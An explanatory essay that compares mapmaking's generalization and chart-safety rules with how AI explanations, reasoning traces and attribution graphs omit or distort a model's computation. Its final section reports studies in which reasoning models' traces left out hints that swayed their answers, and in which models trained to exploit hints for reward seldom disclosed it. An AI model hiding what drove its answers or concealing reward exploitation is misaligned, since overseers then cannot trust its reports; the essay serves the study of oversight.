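# Simplifying AI explanations for human overseers: what mapmaking teaches about leaving things out and saying so

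## Why a readable explanation cannot show everything

An explanation of an AI system tells a person what the system did and why, in a form they can understand. It may be a paragraph of text, a heat map over an image, a diagram, or the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Explanations matter most to overseers, the people who must approve, correct, stop or judge a system using what they can see of it. Examples include a judge who reads a computer's risk score before sentencing and an engineer deciding whether to accept code that an AI agent wrote overnight. Neither can watch the system work, so they act on what they read about it.

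A complete account of how a language model produced an answer would be too long for an overseer to read. Models that reason before answering produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's developer documentation puts the reasoning behind a response at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Twenty thousand tokens is around 15,000 words, or an hour of reading. The model also performs billions of computations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anyone who turns all this into a readable explanation must leave out nearly all of it and will probably alter some of the rest. Mapmakers do the same when they map the ground, and over the past century they have named the different ways of doing it.

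### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the system's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers in language technology to distinguish the two, because many papers treated them as the same. They credited earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter for the distinction.

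A model's explanation can be easy to follow without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. That method works, and a reader would accept the explanation, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw. They guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

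Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes than a sum. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model made its decision just by reading the explanation more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without is not enough either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their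 task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will ever produce a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information. There are far fewer short explanations than ways for a large model to reach an answer, so some quite different computations must share the same explanation, and the reader cannot tell which one the model performed. One case where an explanation method fails therefore proves little, since every method has such cases. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness instead, and to say for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

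Legibility is how easily the intended reader can take in and check an explanation with the time and skill they have. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for how clearly the eye can pick out the parts of an explanation, such as the colours of a heat map, and treats comprehension separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whether a human can follow the reasoning a model writes down. The paper scores this from 0 to 4, and separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the same answer. A language model did the grading, and all five reasoning models tested scored above 97% on legibility and above 95% on coverage, on hard problems they had solved correctly.

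Those are high marks, but the scoring doesn't penalize length or false starts, which can make a text useless to someone with ten minutes to read it, even if each sentence is clear. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for errors in model reasoning, complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and several could not follow it from premises to conclusion once the model had corrected itself or branched off.

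Overseers need skill as well as time to judge an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about whether the code had a security flaw, that model's answer, and the reference answer. The jury had to grade the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the models under review, it got 42% of the grades right, while grading every analysis "correct" would have got 53% right. In one case, the jury accepted reasoning that described a memory overflow, though two human reviewers did not. The overflow could not occur, because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character. The failure was in how the jury read the explanation, so a more faithful explanation would not have fixed it.

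### Four kinds of material

"The model's reasoning" can mean several different things, and Li and colleagues separate four of them, in order of closeness to the computation:

- the internal computation itself, meaning the numbers inside the model as it runs and the paths by which some affect others
- the raw reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer
- a processed trace, which is a summary or filtered version released in place of the raw one
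- the user-facing explanation that appears in an interface or a report

Each step down the list can lose something an overseer needs, or add something that was never there.

Almost nobody oversees AI by examining its internal computation. Anthropic's tracing method captured only a fraction of what the model computed, even on short prompts, and in 2025 understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

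The raw trace is much easier to read, but it is more text from the model, not a recording of the computation. In the sum above, the written method left out both of the paths that produced the answer. Traces can also include steps that contributed nothing to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment that cut traces short at steps that looked made up and compared the results with cuts at matched steps elsewhere in the same traces. The final answer more often survived or improved when the cut fell at a suspect step, which suggests the model had already settled on its answer and was narrating. On some harder tasks, though, the same analysis found that the model really did revise its answer partway through. Even when a model depends on its trace to reach the answer, the derivation in the trace may be wrong, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026)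 found in a study of school mathematics problems.

Most people who use the leading commercial models never see the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation that covers Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models they get no reasoning text unless they ask. OpenAI does not return the raw text through its API. Google also offers only summaries, which are off by default, according to *Gemini thinking*.

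Li and colleagues note that a summary might drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which an overseer would want in order to judge how sure the model was. It might also add coherence that the original lacked, or claims that the original did not support. These worries are reasonable, but Li and colleagues did not test them, because their experiments covered only the raw trace. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders cannot easily check this because they have nothing to compare the summaries with.

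In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured the loss between trace and answer. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose raw traces anyone can read. One kind of hint cited a professor who favoured a wrong option, and another pointed to leaked information. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. Young then searched the trace and the answer separately for telltale words such as "professor" or "leaked".

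| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have missed the influence in about two out of three cases. The share of cases in which the influence appeared only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword.

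The 55.4% figure may be too high because it comes from a crude keyword search. The lists include ordinary words like "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by accident in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. But accident is unlikely to explain most of the figure. For the hints about illicit information, the keywords were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", which seldom appear by chance in an exam question, and the trace-only share was even higher, at 62.7%.

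An overseer therefore has to know which of the four kinds of material they are reading before drawing conclusions from it. Li and colleagues consider a university auditing a tutoring assistant that may defer when someone cites an expert. The raw traces mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases examined, but seven attempts to find where in the model the mention took effect all failed, so nobody knows whether the traces describe what happened. A second model, given the traces, the assistant's answers and the correct answers, sorted all 22 test cases into swayed and unswayed. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. On this evidence, Li and colleagues would let the university use the second model to flag swayed answers, but not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

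### Scale and generalization

A map's scale is the ratio of distance on the map to distance on the ground. At 1:25,000, a road ten metres wide is a visible line 0.4 millimetres across. At a smaller scale of 1:1,000,000, it would be 0.01 millimetres across, too thin to see. If the road matters, the mapmaker draws it anyway, at perhaps half a millimetre, which represents 500 metres on the ground. The mapmaker then has to move the railway beside it, or the two lines will overlap. Even a good small-scale map therefore leaves things out and deliberately shows some of what remains at the wrong size or in the wrong place to keep the map readable.

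Cartographers use the term generalization for reducing and altering detail so that a map is readable at its scale and fit for its purpose. In 1937, the Swiss cartographer Eduard Imhof compared city plans at different scales and listed several forms of generalization. Many other lists have followed. *A typology of operators for maintaining legible map designs at multiple scales* (Roth, Brewer and Stryker, 2011) reviews the main American lists and some European ones, and builds a new list from them.

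The operators that Roth and colleagues list are types of change, while an algorithm is one particular way to carry out an operator. For example, simplifying a line is an operator, and one algorithm for it keeps every fifth point and deletes the rest. Roth and colleagues name seven algorithms for simplifying lines and say there are many more. The distinction is also useful outside mapmaking. Summarising a reasoning trace is a type of change, and giving a certain prompt to a certain model is one way to do it. A bad summary from that prompt does not show that summarising is a mistake.

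Roth and colleagues sort 24 operators into four groups. Content operators decide which features are on the map and how they are classified. Geometry operators change the points, lines and areas that make up a feature. Symbol operators change how a feature looks, such as its colour or size, without changing its underlying shape. Label operators control the text. Most earlier lists concentrated on geometry. Roth and colleagues added the last two groups because changing only the linework usually fails to produce a readable map. They regard symbol and label operators as complements to generalization more than parts of it.

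Cartographers are far from agreeing on names for these operators. The earlier typologies that Roth and colleagues compared include seventeen operators in total, and only simplification appears in every typology. The meaning of that term has also changed. In 1978 the cartographer Arthur Robinson and his colleagues used it for removing any unneeded detail, but cartographers now mostly use it for removing points from a line. Joining several features into one of the same kind has been called amalgamation, agglomeration, dissolution and fusion.

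Several of these operators probably have counterparts in how people explain AI systems. These pairings are analogies, and each row needs testing separately. The analogy is useful in a given row if the AI practice loses the same sort of thing as the map operation, and if what mapmakers know about limiting that loss still works when there is no ground to go back and survey. Some rows look weaker than others. For example, a heat map colours the influential part of an image without enlarging it, which in Roth and colleagues' terms is closer to "enhance", a symbol operator, than to "exaggerate". In the AI column, a feature is a pattern inside a model that researchers can tie to a concept.

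| Operator | What the mapmaker does | AI explanation practice |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Removes features that would be illegible or no longer serve the map's purpose | Cutting minor parts from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt |
| Simplify | Removes points from a line while keeping its overall character | Building a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it |
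| Smooth | Takes small kinks out of a line | Summarising a reasoning trace without its hesitations and wrong turns |
| Merge and aggregate | Replaces several features with one of the same kind, or many points with a single area | Treating a cluster of related features as one unit |
| Reclassify | Regroups features by their attributes, often into fewer classes | Sorting many features into a few broad categories |
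| Label | Adds, removes or repositions names | Describing in a few words what a feature responds to |
| Displace | Shifts a feature off its neighbour while keeping their relative positions | Rewriting a solution so that a reader can check it, even if the model did not reach it that way |
| Exaggerate | Enlarges part of a feature so that it stays visible | Highlighting the most influential parts of an input in a heat map |

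## Leaving features out: selection on maps and in diagrams of a model's computation

The simplest way to make a map readable is to take things off it. Roth and colleagues call this operator "eliminate" and give three reasons to use it. The data may be more precise than the map needs, for example if surveyors recorded every shed and the map is for motorists. The map may have too many types of feature to be readable at its scale. Or a few features from a group may be enough for the map's purpose, so the mapmaker keeps the main rivers and drops the streams.

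All three involve judgement. A computer can measure crowding by counting features per square centimetre, but *Cartographic generalization in a digital environment* points out that someone must first choose the area over which to count and decide whether to keep it fixed. Keeping only the most significant features also requires someone to decide what makes a feature significant.

### How many to keep, and which

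Mapmakers have a formula for how many features to keep. The German cartographer Friedrich Töpfer published it in the 1960s, and it is known as the radical law because of its square root sign:

n_f = n_a × √(M_a / M_f)

Here n_a is the number of features on the source map, and n_f is the number on the new map of the same area. M_a and M_f are the denominators of the two maps' scales, so M is 25,000 for a map at 1:25,000. Suppose a mapmaker redraws a map at that scale, which shows 400 features, at 1:100,000. The ratio of the denominators is 1/4 and its square root is 1/2, so the new map should show 200 features.

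Half the features remain, but the ground that filled a square 40 centimetres across now fills one 10 centimetres across, a sixteenth of the area. The 200 remaining features are therefore eight times as crowded as the original 400. To keep the crowding the same, the mapmaker would have had to keep only 25.

The law specifies only how many features to keep. Any 200 of the 400 would satisfy it, so two mapmakers could both follow it exactly and produce maps with no features in common.

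Mapmakers usually decide what to leave out by ranking features, and they often rank towns by population. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Selective inattention*, an article about a tourist map, suggests zooming out from Boston on a phone to see this. The smaller towns disappear first, then the other large cities of Massachusetts, and finally Boston itself, to make room for New York.

The tourist map in the article did not follow that rule. The South African Tourist Corporation published it in 1978, under apartheid. It shows the city of Bloemfontein but not the large Black settlement just to the east that became the township of Botshabelo in 1979. According to the Leventhal Map & Education Center, Botshabelo had more people than Bloemfontein, but Bloemfontein had far more white people and looked like a European city. The population comparison is a little loose, because the map predates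 the township.

In *Invisible towns* (1990), Stickler, a geographer at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, reported the same pattern in maps of South Africa, which downgraded many large Black settlements or left them out and so gave small white towns a false prominence. Stickler drew a more realistic map and explained that such settlements were hard to map because census data were lacking and some places had no official recognition.

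Even a careful mapmaker could have produced a biased map by working from a biased list of places. *Mapping places and people in a settler society* describes how the places listed in South Africa's official censuses shifted over the 20th century from a selective colonial view towards one closer to where the whole population lived. A mapmaker who ranked the places in an early census strictly by population would have left out the same people the census did. Features can go missing when someone compiles the list or when someone ranks it, and both happen in diagrams of how an AI model works.

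### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a language model got from a prompt to its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used on the sum 36 + 59.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues wanted units that a person could label, but many single neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. So they trained another network, a cross-layer transcoder, to match the output of the neuron blocks while using as few of its own units as possible at any one time. These units are the features in the graph, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for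 a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the neuron blocks with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. The best replacement for the research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

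To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each neuron block's output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add that difference to the imitation. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

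The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the differences that the researchers added back. Each arrow has a number, equal to the activity of the node it leaves multiplied by the strength of the connection. The numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines how active the feature is.

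One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" feed into features that promote a D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. The three routes meet at features that promote "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial weakened too, as expected from the graph.

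### Pruning by influence

On a typical prompt, around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove most of them in three steps:

1. They ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1.
2. They calculate each node's influence on the output. The strength of a route is the product of the numbers along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its routes to the output. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, then B = A + A² + A³ + … gives the total for every pair of nodes, because each power of A covers routes one step longer.
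3. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, which together account for about 80% of the total. They then do the same for the arrows between the remaining nodes, keeping about 98%.

This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, which can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Unlike Töpfer's law, this procedure determines which features stay. Some evidence supports the ranking. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features on 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect on the output better than its activity or its direct connection to the output did. But they call the cut-offs arbitrary, and chose them by hand to keep the graphs a manageable size. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), free software for the same method, lets users set their own cut-offs. Its sample code keeps 80% of the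 influence for nodes and 95% for arrows.

Influence on the next token is also a narrow measure of importance. The graph leaves out features with little influence, even if an overseer would want to know about them. Because the ranking ignores signs, a feature that pushed against the output can rank as high as one that pushed for it.

### What the scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, each from 0 to 1, to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

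For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature P and 20% from feature Q. All of Q's input comes from the prompt, but half of P's comes from an error node. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence on the output starts at the error node, so the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1, P a weight of 0.8 and Q a weight of 0.2. Only P gets input directly from an error node, so the completeness score is (1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8.

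Before pruning, the graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a simpler transcoder that uses separate features for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Since the completeness scores are almost equal, the gap in replacement probably comes from the length of the routes, which tend to be longer in the simpler kind of graph. Each extra step is another chance to pass through an error node. If 80% of the input were explained at every step, a route of three steps would be 51% explained and a route of five steps only 33%.

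When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the nodes they removed as errors, so the score shows what pruning cost. They did this at four settings for a prompt containing another invented acronym:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the top row to the default removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Going one row further removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12, which is between four and five times as much per node. Someone choosing a setting could look for the point where completeness starts to fall faster per node removed, which would be a better reason for the choice than a convenient size.

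Researchers can also leave things out earlier, by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reproduced and extended the method in 2025, compared the two approaches on GPT-2, a small older model. For a given final size, they got the best replacement scores by training a transcoder that used roughly five to ten times as many features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest. Pruning much more than that made the scores worse. Mapmakers have a similar reason to start from a survey more detailed than the map they plan to draw, since they cannot add a town that the surveyors never recorded.

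### Omissions that leave a mark and omissions that do not

An error node is an omission that the reader can see. It has arrows leaving it and none entering, so it shows where the explanation breaks off and how much influence came from the unexplained part, but not what that part was. The closest thing on a map is a blank area labelled "unsurveyed". The 1978 map had no such label to tell tourists that a large settlement was missing.

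Marking unexplained computation with error nodes is most useful when the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, for password-stealing malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not find what triggered the refusal. The graph explained very little, but the error nodes made that clear to readers. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important parts of the computation.

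Other omissions leave no mark. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the text following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, which is the step a reader would care about.

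The graph also contains only active features, though a model's behaviour can depend on a feature staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To understand why the model made up a fact about someone, an overseer would need to know what had suppressed the features for declining. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

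Sometimes a graph is easier to read because the transcoder has skipped part of the model's computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the simpler transcoders produced a seven-step route consisting only of Copenhagen features, and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the seven steps into features in the first layer, and the reinforcement disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

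The small diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues drew them by choosing the most interesting parts of a pruned graph and grouping similar features. They deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem, and for that reason they did not score the diagrams. A reader who sees only the small diagram therefore has no measure of how much is missing from it.

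### Small circuits and backup paths

In related work, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They usually want the smallest circuit that still produces the model's answers. Many methods score every connection in the model by importance and keep a limited number of them. As with Töpfer's law, this raises the question of which ones to keep.

The selection rule can matter a lot even when the number of connections stays the same. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compared several rules on three small models. They measured the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's across a range of circuit sizes. On a task in which GPT-2 had to identify the right person in a sentence, the usual rule gave a gap of 0.041. Reserving a share of the places for connections that helped the model reach the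 right answer reduced the gap to 0.022. But no single rule was best everywhere. On held-out test data, the combination they finally chose made only small improvements and did worse than the usual rule in two of six cases.

The scores themselves may be a poor guide to importance. Nikankin and colleagues also used an exact method that finds the set of connections with the highest possible total score. It raised the total substantially but hardly improved the match with the model. Better selection can't correct bad scores, just as careful drawing can't correct a map based on a biased census. The scores are also unstable. When the researchers recalculated them on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on the sentence task came out as helpful in some samples and harmful in others.

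A circuit can also match the model's answers closely while leaving out part of how the model gets them. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, and either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate and shows that the smallest circuit that best reproduces the model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate. Researchers who look for the smallest circuit that works will therefore leave out the other route, even if their method makes no mistakes.

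The usual way of testing connections makes this worse. Researchers run the model normally, replace the signal on one connection with a corrupted one, and discard the connection if the output barely changes. In an OR gate, where either of two routes is sufficient, cutting just one changes nothing. A method that discards the first route before testing the second will keep the second, because the output now depends on it. A method that tests every connection against the intact model will keep neither. Chen and colleagues classified three common families of methods on this basis. When used in the usual way, two partly recover OR gates, and the third, which estimates all the scores at once, misses them completely.

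A simple check is to remove the circuit from the model and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit was missing something. Chen and colleagues call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness score for attribution graphs. To find the missing parts, they propose also running the usual test in reverse, starting from a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time. When either of two routes can produce the answer, restoring one is enough to bring it back, so researchers find both. The reverse test misses connections that only work together, but the usual test catches those, and the two combined recover the whole circuit. The proofs assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, a considerable simplification. In their experiments on language models, though, OR gates typically did connect several backup routes for the same function.

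An engineer who disables the only route shown in a diagram of a model's circuit, hoping to stop an unwanted behaviour, may find that the behaviour continues through a backup route the diagram left out.

Attribution graphs should be less prone to this, because they record what each feature contributed during the run rather than what happens when someone removes it. If two routes are active, both can appear. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. If pruning had removed the direct route, a reader would have concluded that the model got the answer only by working out the state first.

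A backup that stays inactive until the main route fails is harder to detect. It has no active features during a normal run, so it cannot appear in a standard attribution graph at any pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give one reason an experiment might not match predictions made from the graph, which is that inactive parts of the model might compensate when a feature is suppressed.

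## Omissions that hide a hazard: nautical charts and reports from AI agents

Neither Töpfer's law nor the influence ranking forbids any particular omission. Makers of nautical charts follow a stricter rule, because one missing rock can sink a ship. They may show the water as shallower than it is, but never as deeper.

Peters, Ledoux and Meijers (2014), in *A Voronoi-based approach to generating depth-contours for hydrographic charts*, list this safety rule as one of four constraints. The chart must also be legible, its depth contours (lines joining points of equal depth) must not touch or cross, and the overall shape of the seabed should be recognisable. Making a chart legible means discarding some of the detail that shows the seabed's shape. Chartmakers can balance these two constraints, but they may never break the safety rule or let contours cross.

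### Keeping the shallowest depth

Survey ships measure far more depths, called soundings, than a chart has room for. Suppose a ship takes six soundings along a line and the chartmaker can print only two numbers, one for each group of three.

| Distance along the line (m) | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth (m) | 5 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 31 | 20 |
| Average of each group | 12 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
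| Shallowest of each group | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Even slope between the two shallowest soundings | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

The averages break the rule at three of the six points. The crew of a ship that needs 8 metres of water would trust the 12-metre average and hit the rock at the start of the line, which is only 5 metres down. The average is a fair estimate of the typical depth, but the crew can't tell from it that the rock is there.

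Giving each group its shallowest depth never overstates the water. The price is that a spot 24 metres deep now appears as 5.

Peters and colleagues show that many practitioners keep the shallowest sounding in each group and still get unsafe contours. Contouring software fills in an even slope between the soundings that remain. In the last row of the table, this gives a depth of 11 metres at 200 metres along the line, where the ship measured 7. The sounding over this second rock was dropped because a shallower rock was in the same group. Smaller groups make such errors rarer and less severe but cannot rule them out. Peters and colleagues therefore build a model of the seabed from all the soundings, simplify the model, and draw the contours from that.

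The International Hydrographic Organization, which sets charting standards, tests for this by requiring that no sounding left out between two charted ones be shallower than the shallower of the pair. The 7-metre rock passes because the shallower charted depth is 5 metres. Kastrisios, Dyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *Sailing the Rough Seas of Automated Electronic Navigational Charts Compilation*. *On the Effective Validation of Charted Soundings and Depth Curves* gives a stricter rule, that no measured depth may be shallower than a mariner would expect from the charted depths around it. The rock fails that test, so a chart that leaves it out can be unsafe even if every number printed on it is correct.

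The same reasoning applies to contours. A chartmaker who straightens a wiggly 10-metre line may move it only towards deeper water, so that the strip it crosses counts as shallow. The chartmaker may remove hollows in the seabed but must keep peaks. Kastrisios and colleagues describe a method that keeps every isolated island and enlarges any that would be too small to see.

Too much caution also causes problems. Repeatedly simplifying the seabed can make a usable channel look like dry land. Ships' navigation systems sound alarms based on charted depth, so if a chart shows water as shallower than it is, the alarms go off needlessly and crews learn to ignore them. Kastrisios and colleagues call this "mariner's deafness". Their contour method limits how far a line may move, even in the safe direction.

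### The grounding of Vestas Wind

On the evening of 29 November 2014, the yacht Vestas Wind was sailing from Cape Town to Abu Dhabi in the Volvo Ocean Race when it hit a reef in the Indian Ocean at about 16 knots (30 kilometres an hour). Waves pounded it against the reef for nearly eight hours before the nine people aboard climbed off in the dark, none of them badly hurt. The organisers asked a retired Australian rear admiral and two experienced sailors to investigate. *Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind* (Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley, 2015) concluded that the crew did not know there was any danger nearby.

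The reef is part of the Cargados Carajos Shoals, north-east of Mauritius, which extend over more than 500 square nautical miles, an area larger than Greater London. The shoals have appeared on charts since the 17th century, and the Indian Navy surveyed them between 2008 and 2010. According to Hydro International's *Charting Aspects of the Volvo Ocean Race Stranding*, the yacht's electronic chart had the reef in the right place, and the question was how the chart's makers had selected data for display.

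The chart was C-Map, a commercial product with levels of detail from A, at about 1:3.3 million, to D. At levels A and B and most of C, it showed no reef or islands. In their place was a blue patch for water less than 200 metres deep, with five depths printed on it, the shallowest 20 metres. Official paper charts showed the reef at every scale that Oxenbould and colleagues examined, including 1:45 million, where the whole reef would be about 1.5 millimetres long.

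The skipper and the navigator looked at the shoals on the chart several times in the days before the accident. They decided that the blue patch was an underwater mountain with at least 40 metres of water over it. A depth of 46 metres stood out near the middle of the patch, but the number 20, at the southern end, was in black on mid-blue and blurred into a contour line.

The crew misread the chart, but reading it correctly might not have saved them. The yacht needed nearly 5 metres of water, so 20 would still have looked like plenty, though Oxenbould and colleagues think it might have worried the crew more. The chart broke the safety rule under the mariner's-expectation test, because anyone who read all five depths and estimated the depths between them would have expected at least 20 metres of water where there was dry land.

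The mistake also weakened the checks that might have caught it. The navigator, expecting no danger, went to sleep about three hours before the grounding. The radar was off, and nobody had set the alarm in one of the navigation programs for shallow water on the charted route. A small screen just inside the hatch had a basic built-in chart that did show the reef, and it could have given 45 minutes' warning if someone had switched it to the chart and looked. The crew on deck expected disturbed water over the supposed mountain, so they were not alarmed when they saw it 23 seconds before the impact. Oxenbould and colleagues judged most of these decisions reasonable for people who believed the water was deep.

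### Why the clues on the screen failed

Several things on the screen pointed to the reef. The name included the word "Shoals", which suggests shallow water, but the name also fitted an underwater mountain. A boundary line ran around the area 12 nautical miles from the islands. Such boundaries are measured from land, so there had to be land inside it, but the line was faint against the blue and looked like a depth contour.

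The most direct clue was chart bounds, a feature that outlines any area that has a more detailed chart. The navigator had switched it on. Most of the other navigators in the race noticed the shoals because of this outline, a similar overlay or the blue colouring. They zoomed in and were generally surprised by what they found. Oxenbould and colleagues do not know why the outline did not prompt Vestas Wind's navigator to zoom in.

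Their findings suggest some possible reasons. The outline shows that more detail exists but not whether the detail is a reef or just a better survey of deep water. The navigation software, Expedition, also loaded the detailed chart only if the user first moved the view inside the outline and then zoomed in. Someone who zoomed in fully on the 46-metre depth, which was outside the outline, would have seen nothing new. Moving the view across to the reef at that zoom would not have revealed it either.

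The outline did not appear on every screen either. The yacht had two laptops for navigation and one licence for detailed charts, which worked on only one laptop at a time. During the last watch before the grounding, the skipper checked the shoals on the laptop used for planning the route around the weather, which showed neither the detailed charts nor the outlines.

Oxenbould and colleagues, who were instructed not to apportion blame, named deficient cartography and the crew's deficient use of charts and other navigational information as contributing factors. The crew had paper charts aboard but did not check them, and the team had not bought a second licence. In their defence, the organisers had changed the course limits the evening before the start, which brought the shoals into the permitted area after the navigator had done most of the planning.

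Oxenbould and colleagues argued that navigators should be able to rely on seeing land on a chart at every scale. They did not think it was good practice to expect people to work out the danger from chart bounds or boundary lines. They could not explain why the reef was missing. Jeppesen, which made the chart, answered their questions but insisted on reviewing the report, so they did not use its answers. Jeppesen's licence warned that the data were inadequate as a primary means of navigation.

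Reuters reported that the inquiry had blamed the crew for failing to spot the reef, but that was only half of what the inquiry found. The six other boats avoided the reef, so a crew could manage with that chart, though some of them passed in daylight. If a chart is safe only when every navigator follows up every clue, a tired navigator will eventually miss a hazard. Official electronic charts show reefs and islands in a base display that users cannot hide at any scale, but the popular racing software could not use those charts.

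### Hints that reasoning traces leave out

For someone overseeing an AI system, the equivalent of a reef is a fact that would change their decision, such as the model having taken its answer from an unreliable source instead of working it out. Researchers can study such cases by planting the source themselves.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an overseer should not take length as a sign of openness. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned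 this less than 2% of the time.

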